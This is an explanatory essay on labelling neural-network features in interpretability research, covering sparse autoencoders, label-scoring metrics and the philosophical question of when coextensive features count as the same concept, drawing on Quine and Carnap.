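# Naming learned features by the inputs that activate them, and when coextensive features are the same concept

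## Features, labels, extension and intension

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. At each layer, a network represents its input, such as a sentence or a picture, as a long list of numbers. These lists make up its internal state. Researchers often pick one of these numbers, find the inputs for which it is high, and name it after what those inputs have in common. For example, they would name a number "dog" if it is high for pictures of dogs and low for everything else.

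Several names can fit the same inputs. If every dog picture in the collection also shows a lawn, and no other picture does, then "dog" and "lawn" fit equally well, and a feature that tracked dogs would look the same as one that tracked lawns. This raises the question of whether the two stand for the same concept. Philosophers of language studied the general form of that question before neural networks existed, and their terms "extension" and "intension" apply here with a few adjustments.

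### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a number read off a network's internal state for each input. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use the term "unit" for any scalar function of the network's inputs. The simplest feature is a neuron. If h(x) is the list of d numbers that one layer holds when the network processes input x, then neuron k is the entry hₖ(x).

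*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recounts how early researchers looked for neurons whose activations matched visual concepts a person would recognise, and found some. Many neurons are hard to name this way because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute polysemanticity largely to superposition, in which a network spreads each concept over many neurons and so represents more concepts than it has neurons.

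That is a reason to look at directions as well. A direction is a list of d weights, v. Its activation on x is the weighted sum v·h(x) = v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … over all d entries. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Many of the features that now get labels come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's internal state as a sum of a few learned directions. It works in two steps. The encoder computes

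z = ReLU(Eh + b)

where E is a matrix of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry zᵢ is the activation of one SAE feature. The decoder then rebuilds the state (leaving out a constant offset):

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is a fixed vector, the feature's decoder direction, and the feature adds it to the rebuilt state in proportion to its activation. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following quantity small on average over a large body of text:

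‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term grows when the rebuilt state is wrong, the second grows when many features are active, and λ sets the balance between them. On any one input, most of the zᵢ end up at zero. Researchers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could shrink the activations and lengthen the directions to match, which would lower the penalty without making the activations sparser.

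An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input through a narrow middle layer, but an SAE's middle layer is far wider than the state it reconstructs (*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, 2026). *DECODE* (2026) gives the typical size as 16,384 to 262,144 features. Few of these features closely match a single neuron. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, compared a random subset of SAE features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less.

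SAE designs differ in when a feature counts as active. The penalty in the formula above lowers activations, so a feature can have a low activation on an input where its concept is plainly present. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, so a feature can be inactive simply because k others were stronger. Which inputs activate a feature therefore depends partly on the SAE's design.

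This training produces features without labels. A label, which is a short description of what a feature responds to, is added afterwards, and there are too many features for people to label them all by hand. In the usual pipeline, which McCann (2026) describes in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, a language model is given the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, which is then scored on how well it predicts the feature's activity on new text. Such labels describe the inputs that activate a feature. Oikarinen and colleagues call them input-based and distinguish them from output-based explanations, which describe how the network's output changes when someone alters the feature's activation.

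A label expresses a concept, that is, a way of classifying inputs. "German" sorts messages into those in German and all the others.

### From a dataset to an activation set

To find out which inputs activate a feature, researchers choose a collection of inputs, called the probing dataset, and record the feature's activations on it. The dataset may be part of the network's training data or a set built for the purpose. The activation pattern is the list of the feature's strengths on every input in the dataset. Researchers can record one number per pixel, per token (a word or a piece of one), or per whole input. For a whole message, they might keep the highest value among its tokens.

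The second choice is a threshold. The activation set consists of the inputs on which the feature is stronger than the threshold, so a different threshold gives a different set. Zero is a natural threshold for an SAE feature, since the feature is exactly zero on most inputs. Neurons and directions are rarely exactly zero, so they need a different threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues count a top fraction of the activations as active, such as 5%, and typically choose the fraction by trying out values on a small group of neurons.

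Their toy case shows what an activation set can determine. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron is active on the first three. A candidate label's score is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the label, divided by the number that do at least one of the two. "Pet" correctly scores highest, at 1, followed by "dog" at 0.67, "animal" at 0.5 and "cat" at 0.33. But "dog or cat" fits the same three pictures and would also score 1, and no score that depends only on which of the six pictures fit a label can rank one above the other.

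The following invented example has the same structure, with two features in place of two labels. A company has ten customer messages on file.

| Messages | Language | Content | Feature G | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | German | complaint | active | active |
| 6 to 10 | English | praise | inactive | inactive |

Feature G responds to German messages on any topic, and feature C responds to complaints in any language. Both have the activation set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. An English complaint would activate only C, and a German thank-you note would activate only G, but the file contains neither.

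The activation patterns can still differ. Suppose message 4 is a mild note about a late parcel, written entirely in German. G might activate at 0.9 on it and C at only 0.3. With a threshold of 0.1, message 4 belongs to both activation sets. With a threshold of 0.5, it belongs only to G's, so the two sets no longer match.

So "the two features have the same activations" can mean at least three things, in order of increasing strength:

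1. They have the same activation set on a given dataset, at stated thresholds.
2. They have the same activation pattern on that dataset: equal strength on every input in it.
3. They have the same activations on every possible input, in the dataset or out of it.

Features that agree on every possible input must have the same pattern on any dataset, and features with the same pattern have the same activation set at any shared threshold. The converses are false. As described, G and C have the same activation set at a threshold of 0.1 but different patterns. Even if C's strengths matched G's on all ten messages, the two features would still differ on English complaints. Requiring equal strengths is stricter than what most researchers do, since they tend to compare patterns by correlation, which ignores differences of scale. A dataset can refute the claim that two features agree on every possible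 input, but it cannot establish that claim unless it contains every input.

### Extension and intension

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) defines the extension of a general term as the class of all things the term is true of. His pair "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" has become the standard illustration of terms that are "perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning". If every animal with one organ also has the other, the two terms apply to exactly the same creatures. But one term is about an organ that pumps blood and the other is about an organ that filters it, and nobody could learn from the meanings alone that animals with one organ also have the other.

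The same point holds for names. Gottlob Frege's example, which Quine repeats, is the Evening Star and the Morning Star. Both are the planet Venus, but people learned this only through astronomical observation, so the two expressions cannot have meant the same all along. Frege called what an expression means its *Sinn* and what it refers to its *Bedeutung*, usually translated as sense and reference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* finds earlier versions of the distinction in the Port-Royal Logic and in John Stuart Mill, and credits Rudolf Carnap with the terms that became standard, intension for what a term means and extension for what it applies to.

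Carnap also gave a way to define intensions exactly. A state-description specifies whether each basic statement of a language is true, and so describes one complete way things might be. Carnap's semantics evaluates formulas at one state-description at a time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains, and Richard Montague later built a semantics for natural language on it. In this tradition, one can model an intension as a rule that takes a possible situation and returns the term's extension in that situation. Two terms are coextensive if their rules return the same extension in the actual world, and have the same intension if their rules return the same extension in every possible world. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" have different extensions in any situation where some animal has a heart but, instead of kidneys, another organ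 that cleans its blood. An intension doesn't need a human speaker. Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and synonymy in natural languages*, applied the notion even to a robot, a thought experiment that Allen, in *Carnap’s Robot Redux*, extends to language models.

The model requires a prior decision about which situations are possible. Quine raised this objection to state-descriptions. If they can combine basic statements freely, one of them will make both "John is a bachelor" and "John is married" true, and "no bachelor is married" will no longer be true by meaning alone. Ruling out that combination requires already knowing what "bachelor" means. Quine also objected more generally that, even if we grant that meanings exist, it is unclear when we have two meanings and when we have only one.

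A feature's activation set is the counterpart of a concept's extension, but it covers only the inputs in the probing dataset and depends on a threshold. Two concepts are coextensive on a dataset when they apply to the same inputs in it, even if they differ on other inputs. This is a much weaker relation than the one between having a heart and having kidneys, which perhaps coincide in every actual creature, so that distinguishing them requires imagining an animal with only one of the two. If the German messages in a dataset of ten are also the only complaints, a single English complaint from outside the dataset is enough to distinguish being in German from complaining.

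For features, agreeing on every possible input is the closest counterpart to having the same intension, with inputs in place of situations. The fit is loose because an input to a language model is a text, and a text can describe a creature with a heart and no kidneys whether or not such a creature exists.

### Vehicle and content

"Feature" has a second common use, which causes confusion here. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word sometimes refers to a component inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Philosophers who study representation distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, from the content, which is what that state stands for. On a map, the blue line is the vehicle and the river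 is the content.

An earlier post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples of papers that use "feature" for both vehicles and contents. In a 2020 article on vision networks, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of vehicles. In the same article, they described a neuron that responds to cats' eyes and the fronts of cars, "not some subtle shared feature", where "feature" means something in the picture. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for contents, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but sometimes also called directions and neurons features.

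Since then, "feature" has more often meant the vehicle than the content. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four things inside the model that interpretability researchers call features: single neurons, linear directions, the learned directions of an SAE, and the nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork that carries out some task). Barez and colleagues also include the content in their definition: a feature is a geometric structure in activation space that belongs to some concept, predicts the concept's presence and helps cause its expression. An SAE unit that corresponded to no concept would therefore not be a feature. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends "feature" as the neutral word because some units may not correspond to concepts in the philosophers' sense, and others may correspond to whole propositions.

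It is simplest to use "feature" only for the vehicle, whether or not it stands for anything. A property is a characteristic that an input has or lacks, and a concept is a way of classifying inputs. G is then a feature, being in German is a property of messages 1 to 5, and the label "German" expresses a concept. G and C are two features because they are two numbers computed separately. The open question is whether they have the same content, as "sofa" and "couch" do, or different contents, as "heart" and "kidney" do.

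### Three forms of the question

The question comes up in different practical settings, and the available evidence differs between them.

Sometimes one feature has two candidate labels. An analyst who has found G and has only the ten messages as evidence can equally well label it "German" or "complaint". The analyst wants to know which of these two concepts, if either, G stands for, and there is no second feature whose direction or effects can be compared with G's.

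G and C might also belong to the same SAE, in which case anyone counting its concepts has to decide whether they are one or two. Labels are a poor guide to this. McCann examined 722 SAE features that experts had annotated by hand in two small language models and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 of them, although the annotators' notes record that some were active in algebra, some in scientific writing, and some in several languages. The standard scoring method checks a label against the inputs that activate the feature, and McCann proves that two features with the same label and the same activation set on the test data must get the same score. If G and C were both labelled "complaint" and tested on the ten messages, both would get perfect scores.

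The two features may also come from different SAEs or different models. G could belong to one SAE and C to a second SAE trained on the same network from another seed, the random starting point of a training run. Or C could come from another network with a different number of neurons, in which case researchers can't compare the two directions without first working out a translation between the networks' internal states. Whether separate models learn the same features is a research question known as universality. Barez and colleagues find support for a weak form of it, in which similar features and circuits recur across models, and less for the strong form, in which the internal representations converge on one shared format. Any such finding depends on a rule for when two features count as the same.

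Williams and colleagues ask what fixes a vehicle's content, and mention its relations to inputs, outputs, training examples and other vehicles as candidates. Views on when two features are the same concept divide along similar lines. On one view, a concept is its activation set, so G and C are the same concept as far as the ten messages go. Another view requires the features to agree on inputs outside the dataset as well, so an English complaint would count against G and C being the same concept. A causal view requires them to have the same effects on what the model does, and a geometric view requires them to share a direction in the internal state. The remaining proposals appeal to further facts, such as how training produced a feature or how it relates to the model's other features. Some philosophers doubt that anything fixes a feature's concept.

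## The view that a concept is its activation set

Under the simplest rule, two features stand for the same concept if the same inputs activate them. In the company's file, features G and C are both active only on messages 1 to 5, so judged on that file alone, they stand for the same concept. A label is right for a feature if it applies to exactly the inputs in the feature's activation set, and two labels that apply to the same inputs are equally right. This is the extensional view, which probably few researchers would defend as an account of what words mean. But the usual methods for scoring a label depend only on how strongly each input activates the feature and whether the label fits that input, so researchers often proceed as if the view were true.

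### What speaks for it

Anyone who has the network, the dataset and the threshold can compute a feature's activation set, and everyone will get the same set. Two analysts may disagree about whether a mild note about a late parcel is a complaint, but they will still agree that it activated feature C at 0.3.

Sets also have a clear rule for counting, since two sets are the same exactly when they have the same members. This was Quine's reason for preferring classes to attributes (roughly, properties). If the heart and kidney terms in Quine's pair are coextensive, they pick out a single class, but it is harder to say whether having a heart and having a kidney are one attribute or two. If a difference in meaning makes them two, then counting attributes raises the same problem Quine saw in counting meanings. Classes avoid that problem, and Quine held that they could replace attributes where science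 seems to need them. Critics answer that requiring a clear rule for counting is too strict, because some of the things Quine accepted also lack one. For features, the rule has a practical advantage, because a program can count the distinct activation sets in an SAE with 16,384 features, whereas nobody can count the meanings without first deciding how to tell them apart.

The view also makes labels testable. A label that has to match an activation set implies whether the feature should activate on each input in the dataset, and each of these predictions can turn out wrong.

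### The labelling pipeline

Researchers test labels in four steps, which for feature G would go as follows.

1. **Collect.** Run the network on the probing dataset and record which inputs activate the feature. For G, these are messages 1 to 5.
2. **Propose.** A person or a language model reads those inputs and writes a short description, such as "German".
3. **Mark.** Someone goes through the dataset without looking at the activations and gives each input a 1 if the label fits and a 0 if it doesn't. "German" gets a 1 on messages 1 to 5 and a 0 on the rest.
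4. **Score.** Compare the marks with the activations.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this for image networks by starting from existing annotations. They merged several image collections into one, called Broden, in which annotators had already marked which pixels showed which objects, parts and materials, and which whole images showed which scenes and textures. To propose a label for a neuron, they searched a fixed list of 1,197 concepts. In the networks they studied, a neuron has one activation for each location in the picture. They set each neuron's threshold so that its activations exceeded it at 0.5% of all locations in the dataset. They then scored each concept by the same ratio as in the example of the six animal pictures, called the intersection over union (IoU), but counted pixels instead of pictures. The neuron received the label with the highest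 IoU, provided that it was above 0.04.

An IoU cutoff of 0.04 is far from requiring the two sets to match. If the active region and the concept cover equally many pixels, an IoU of 0.04 means that only about 8% of each overlaps the other. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cutoff changed how many neurons counted as detectors but left the ranking of networks stable. They also showed human raters the image patches that most activated each neuron and asked whether the label described them. Among neurons that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden had few suitable names for simple colours and textures.

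One experiment by Bau and colleagues gives the extensional view some support. They replaced the 256 neurons of one layer with 256 random directions at right angles to each other, which together carry exactly the same information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a direction fell by 80%. A match with a concept is therefore evidence about the particular neuron, and not simply a result of having over a thousand labels to choose from.

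Other details of the method fit the view less well. A neuron could pass the cutoff for several concepts, and Bau and colleagues kept only the top one. The method labelled one neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and a crosswalk in a photograph is often a set of horizontal lines. Broden also depended on judgements about meaning, made before anyone measured an activation. Its builders decided which labels from the different collections were synonyms and merged them, and they removed 29 overly general labels, such as "machine" for "car".

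Language models removed the need for a fixed list. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label the neurons of an older model, GPT-2. To propose a label, the labelling model receives a text with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation of what activates the neuron (Atkinson and Feucht 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). To score the label, a language model given only the label and a text predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

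This made it possible to label every neuron in the network. According to OpenAI's summary under the same title, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had a label that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of labels scored poorly. Scores rose when the researchers asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and revised the label based on the neuron's activations on them. OpenAI also acknowledges that even a high-scoring label may do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, since it only describes a correlation.

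The high scores overstated the labels' accuracy, even on ordinary text. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) read each label as the claim that the neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to the labelled concept, which is almost exactly the extensional view. By that standard, even the labels in which Bills and colleagues had most confidence had high error rates. The way the scores are calculated partly explains why they were too high.

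### Recall, precision and overlap

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that nearly all the ways researchers have scored labels have the same form, although they look unrelated. Let a be the list of a feature's activations on the dataset, one entry per input, and let c be the list of marks for a label, in the same order. Each of these scores is a function s(a, c). The studies differ in where the marks come from (annotators, paid raters, a language model), in whether an entry stands for a pixel, a token or a whole input, and in the function s.

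For the simplest functions, both lists contain only 0s and 1s. Write a·c for the number of inputs that are active and also fit the label, Σa for the number that are active, and Σc for the number that fit. Then:

recall = a·c / Σa

precision = a·c / Σc

IoU = a·c / (Σa + Σc − a·c)

When researchers treat the label as a prediction of the feature's activity, recall is the share of active inputs that fit the label, and precision is the share of fitting inputs that are active. Some researchers instead treat the feature as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two terms, so readers need to know which convention a paper uses before they can interpret its precision figure.

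The six animal pictures show why the choice of function matters. The neuron is active on the first three (a dog, a cat and another dog), so a = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0).

| Label | c | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

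"Animal" is too broad, but it has perfect recall, as "pet" does, because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. "Dog" and "cat" are too narrow, yet they match the perfect precision of "pet" because every picture they fit activates the neuron. Only IoU ranks "pet" above every other label, because it penalizes both kinds of error.

Many studies nevertheless report only recall, often without using the word. Raters see the inputs that activate a feature most and judge whether the label describes them. This takes less work, since nobody has to mark the inputs on which the feature is inactive. But the label "customer message" would get a perfect score for G on that test.

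Oikarinen and colleagues based two tests for scoring functions on the example of the animal pictures. In the missing-labels test, they took the marks for a correct label and changed each 1 to a 0 with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they changed randomly chosen 0s to 1s until there were about twice as many 1s as before, which imitates a label that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. A function passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. They required this both for real neurons in image and language models and for simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

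Of 18 functions, five passed:

- IoU
- the F1-score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU
- ordinary (Pearson) correlation
- cosine similarity, which measures the angle between the two lists
- the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over every cutoff for counting a graded mark as a 1

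The other functions mostly failed because concepts are rare. Suppose a feature is active on 10 inputs out of 10,000. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which activity and mark agree, is 1 for the correct label. A label that misses half of the ten still has an accuracy of 0.9995, because it agrees with the feature on the 9,990 inputs where the feature is inactive. SAE features are designed to be rarely active, so this is normal for them.

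The tests also explain the problem with the GPT-2 labels. Correlation passes when the inputs are a random sample, but Bills and colleagues calculated it on a sample in which half of the texts were the neuron's strongest activators and the other half were random. When Oikarinen and colleagues sampled this way, extra labels lowered the score for only about 60% of real neurons, compared with 99.9% under random sampling. With so many strong activators in the sample, correlation behaves much like recall, so labels that are too broad can still score well.

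They also compared the functions on neurons whose correct label is known, mainly those in the final layer of an image classifier, where training assigns each neuron a class. They measured how consistently each function ranked correct pairings of neuron and label above wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. The functions that use the strength of each activation did somewhat better than those that apply a threshold first, probably because the threshold discards information. Hidden neurons may behave differently, but a defender of the extensional view still seems better off identifying a concept with an activation pattern than with an activation set.

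### Why coextensive labels tie

Both tests work by changing c, so they don't apply to two different labels with the same c. A short proof settles that case. Let c₁ and c₂ be the marks for two labels on some dataset.

1. If the labels are coextensive on the dataset, every input gets the same mark under both, so c₁ = c₂.
2. Therefore s(a, c₁) = s(a, c₂), for every feature a and every scoring function s.

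In the company's file, the marks for "German" and for "complaint" are both (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Both labels therefore have a recall, precision and IoU of 1 for feature G and for feature C. They would also tie on a feature they matched less well. For a third feature, active only on messages 1 to 4, both would have an IoU of 0.8. McCann's result covers the reverse case, in which the label is fixed and the features differ but have the same activation set.

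The proof assumes that the two recorded lists of marks are equal, but they can differ if marks are fractions, such as the share of raters who think the label fits. Suppose every rater agrees that message 4, the mild note about a late parcel, is in German, but only 60% would call it a complaint. Its mark is then 1 for "German" and 0.6 for "complaint". If C's activation is 0.3 on message 4 and 0.9 on the other four complaints, its correlation is 0.99 with the marks for "complaint" and 0.92 with the marks for "German". If G's activation is 0.9 on all five, its correlations are 0.97 with "complaint" and 1 with "German". Each feature now gets the right label from the same ten messages. Rounding the marks to 0 or 1 would bring the tie back, and so would replacing message 4 with a furious letter that every rater called a complaint. Graded marks help only when the dataset contains borderline cases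 of one concept that are clear cases of the other.

Some researchers avoid the form s(a, c) by asking people to write the correct description of a neuron, then measuring how closely a candidate label's wording matches it. This could rank "German" above "complaint". But Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this method assumes a single correct description exists and that someone has found it. In the main example they discuss, the people writing the descriptions saw only the inputs that activated the neuron most, so given messages 1 to 5, they would have had to guess the correct description.

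### Carrying a label from one model to another

Activation sets are especially useful for comparing models. A researcher can run the same text through two networks and check whether the same passages activate a feature in each, without mapping one network's internal states onto the other's.

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) used this to label features in four language models at once. The models come from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families and have between one and two billion parameters each. Each would ordinarily need its own SAE and labels, but Ognev and colleagues trained a single dictionary of 32,768 entries, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Every entry corresponds to four features, one in each model. The researchers wanted to know whether one label could serve for all four. The models split text into tokens differently, so a program first finds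 stretches of tokens that decode to the same text, and the comparison uses each model's state at the end of a stretch.

For each entry, the comparison used the 50 places in a large text sample where each model's feature was most active. A median of 31.5 of the 50 places coincided between two models, with each model's active entries determined independently. With separately trained SAEs, where each feature was paired with its best-correlated partner in the other model, the median was 13.5, compared with about zero expected by chance.

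The labels carried over reasonably well between models. Ognev and colleagues scored them on clarity, roughly how reliably text written to fit a label activates the feature, and kept the 17% or so that reached 0.9 in at least one model. The average clarity of these labels across the models was 0.85, compared with 0.98 for only the label-model pairs that were themselves clear. Purity, which measures how far a feature's activity is confined to inputs that fit the label, was 0.40, compared with 0.46. Moving a label to another model therefore lowered its scores only slightly, but the labels were already loose by the standard of "all and only". Agreement between models was also much stronger for inputs than for effects. Across pairs of models, the clarity and purity scores had correlations above 0.9, while the score for what happens when someone alters the feature had a correlation of 0.37.

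Some of the coincidence comes from the training. In about half of the training steps, the four models choose the active entries together, and each model's activations must also help to rebuild the others' internal states. Because of this effect, which Ognev and colleagues acknowledge, the figures for models choosing entries alone matter more. They also froze the dictionary with its labels and fitted new models to it. For six entries that they had checked closely, the entries were active in the same contexts in three added models as in the original four, sharing up to 44 of the 50 places where activation was strongest. The labels predate the new models, but training a new encoder still rewards selecting the entries that the original models select.

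In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) had earlier built a shared dictionary for three image models, DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT, and measured agreement in a way that is closer to comparing activation sets. For each dictionary entry and each model, they took the image patches on which the feature was above a threshold in that model and calculated the fraction on which it was above the threshold in all three. If this fraction is 1 for every model, the three activation sets are identical. It was between 0.5 and 0.8 for the hundred or so entries that contribute most to rebuilding the models' states. Overall, it was 0.27 for DinoV2, 0.34 for SigLIP and 0.33 for ViT, so most of the patches that activated a typical entry in one model did not activate it in all three.

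They also report firing entropy, a measure that gives more favorable results. It reaches its maximum of 1 when an entry is active equally often in every model, and over a thousand of the 6,144 entries scored at or near that maximum. Identical activation sets must have equal counts, but equal counts don't show that the sets are identical. An entry active on 100 patches in each model would score 1 even if the three sets of 100 had no patch in common.

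In both studies, the researchers treat features as the same concept when their activations overlap a great deal. If the activation sets had to be identical, almost no features would count as shared. But relaxing that requirement loses some of the clarity that made the view attractive. Identity is transitive: if A is the same set as B, and B the same as C, then A is the same as C. Sharing 30 of 50 places is not transitive, because A and B can share 30 places, and B and C can share 30, while A and C share as few as 10. Anyone who counts concepts by overlap has to decide how to count them in such cases.

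### Accidental coextension

The main objection to the extensional view is that activation sets can coincide by accident. Perhaps the company's German customers happened to write only when something had gone wrong. Being in German doesn't make a message a complaint, but on this view the two concepts are the same because their activation sets match in the file. If the company then used G to route complaints to the right desk, no complaint in English would reach it.

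Similar but less clear-cut cases occur in real models. One entry in the dictionary of Thasarathan and colleagues was active on brown grass in photographs. When they generated images to activate it as strongly as possible, some models' images also contained birds, which suggests that animals contribute to the activation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences, and its activation set would be the same either way. Ognev and colleagues searched their dictionary for 13 families of concepts, using pairs of texts that differed in the concept, and most candidates failed their checks. They discarded any candidate whose strongest activations on new text followed a topic that merely tends to accompany the concept.

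Defenders can reply that this is a problem with small datasets. One English complaint is enough to distinguish "German" from "complaint", and a large enough sample will almost certainly contain one. If 1% of the company's messages are complaints in English, the probability that a random sample of n messages contains none is 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for ten messages, 5% for 300, and less than one in 20,000 for a thousand. In the SharedSAE results, classifications did change with more data. On a sample of 20,000 tokens, Ognev and colleagues classed some entries as specific to one model because only that model used them often enough. When they extended the sample to 100,000 tokens, only 22% of those entries kept the classification, and 36% turned out to be shared. By contrast, 92% of the entries classed as shared by all four models kept that classification.

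This reply works for the particular example and is sound advice, but the calculation assumes that English complaints arrive at some steady rate. If the file comes only from a branch that never receives them, the rate is zero and more messages from that branch won't help. More examples also won't help with hearts and kidneys if no creature has one without the other. A dataset's source can matter more than its size, as Oikarinen and colleagues note in recalling an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT, whose neurons seemed to have quite different meanings on different datasets.

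No finite dataset can break every tie between labels. "German" and "German, unless it mentions a giraffe" mark the same inputs in any collection without a German message about giraffes. Nobody would propose the longer label, but both labels get the same score on such a collection. A larger collection takes more work to mark, and most of the added inputs will be irrelevant to a given tie. Writing the missing message takes less work. Huang and colleagues do something like this when they generate new texts to fit a label and check whether the neuron is active on them.

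The reply also raises a problem for the view it is meant to defend. Suppose that an English complaint arrives tomorrow and activates C but not G. Most people would say that G and C were different concepts all along and that the old file contained no message that separated them. But then the activation set on the file was only evidence about the concept, and G and C are different because they respond differently to messages outside the file. One could instead hold that sameness of concept is always relative to a dataset. G and C would then be the same concept on the old file and different concepts on the new one, although neither feature has changed.

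## The view that two features must also agree outside the dataset

If an English complaint activated C but not G, most people would conclude that the two features had stood for different concepts all along. This judgement reflects the view that two features stand for the same concept exactly when they agree on every admissible input, whether or not it is in the dataset. Two features agree on an input if both are active on it or both are inactive, and an input is admissible if it counts for the comparison. The hardest problem for the view is deciding which inputs are admissible, which the definition leaves open.

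### Carnap's test for intensions

Carnap defended a similar view about words. Two linguists study the German of a man called Karl, and they agree on which actual things he would call a "Pferd". One translates the word as "horse" and the other as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, both translations have the same extension, and Karl's behaviour with actual animals can't favour either. Carnap took Quine to think that the choice between them is a matter of convenience, with no right answer, but he argued that a linguist can also ask about possible cases. If Karl sees a picture of a horse with a horn on its forehead and declines to call it a "Pferd", that is evidence for "horse".

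Carnap's other example concerns words that apply to nothing. A dictionary that translated "Einhorn" as "goblin" and "Kobold" as "unicorn" would get every extension right, because all four words have empty extensions. The same problem arises for features that are inactive on a whole dataset. On the company's ten messages, a feature for giraffes and a feature for chess openings would both have empty activation sets, so they would count as the same concept on the extensional view.

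For Carnap, the intension of a word for a speaker is roughly the general condition an object must meet before the speaker is willing to apply the word to it. For a feature, the counterpart is the rule that takes any input and returns "active" or "inactive". Arbital's *Intension vs. extension* uses the term differently. For a network that sorts cat photos from other photos, it defines the extension as the set of pictures the network accepts, including its mistakes, and the intension as the network itself, with all its weights. Two networks that accepted the same pictures by different calculations would therefore differ in intension under Arbital's definition but not under Carnap's, which considers only the results. Carnap's definition also gives the same intension to any two properties that coincide on every possible input.

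Carnap described two ways to find out how something would respond. For example, one can learn whether a car can reach a certain acceleration by driving it, or by studying the motor and calculating. Only the first method was feasible for people. Carnap thought the second would be more powerful for a robot whose blueprint is available, since it could give a general answer instead of covering one case at a time.

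The first method works very well on networks. Karl might refuse to answer questions about unicorns, but a researcher can run a network on a million texts and record the activations of two features on each. Nobody has to label which texts are complaints, because the researcher compares the features only with each other.

The second method occasionally works too. An SAE feature with encoder weights e and offset b has the activation ReLU(e·h + b) on an internal state h. If two features of one SAE have the same e and b, they agree on every input, so no testing is necessary. If their weights and offsets differ by more than a common scale factor, some conceivable state h activates only one of them. But it is usually far too hard to work out from the weights of a large model whether any input puts the network into such a state, so researchers run inputs instead.

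### Choosing inputs that separate the candidates

An analyst labeling a single feature from the ten messages has at least four simple labels to choose from. All fit those messages perfectly, but each predicts a different pair of results on two new messages, a German note praising a quick delivery and an English complaint about a broken kettle.

| Label | German praise | English complaint |
|---|---|---|
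| German | active | inactive |
| complaint | inactive | active |
| German complaint | inactive | inactive |
| German or complaint | active | active |

The analyst should write several messages of each kind, since the kettle complaint may also be shorter than the messages on file or name a product that none of them mentions.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general point with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Evidence about a feature likewise narrows the hypotheses to an equivalence class, the set that the tests so far cannot distinguish. The two new messages distinguish "German" from "complaint", but they don't distinguish "German" from "German, unless it mentions a giraffe".

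Some labels in use fail such tests. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features, labelled as being about web development. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature at all. It responded only to code in the programming language Dart. Neuronpedia labelled another feature as third-person singular verbs, but the word "Hates" in film titles activated it. "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the label could fit every example its author saw.

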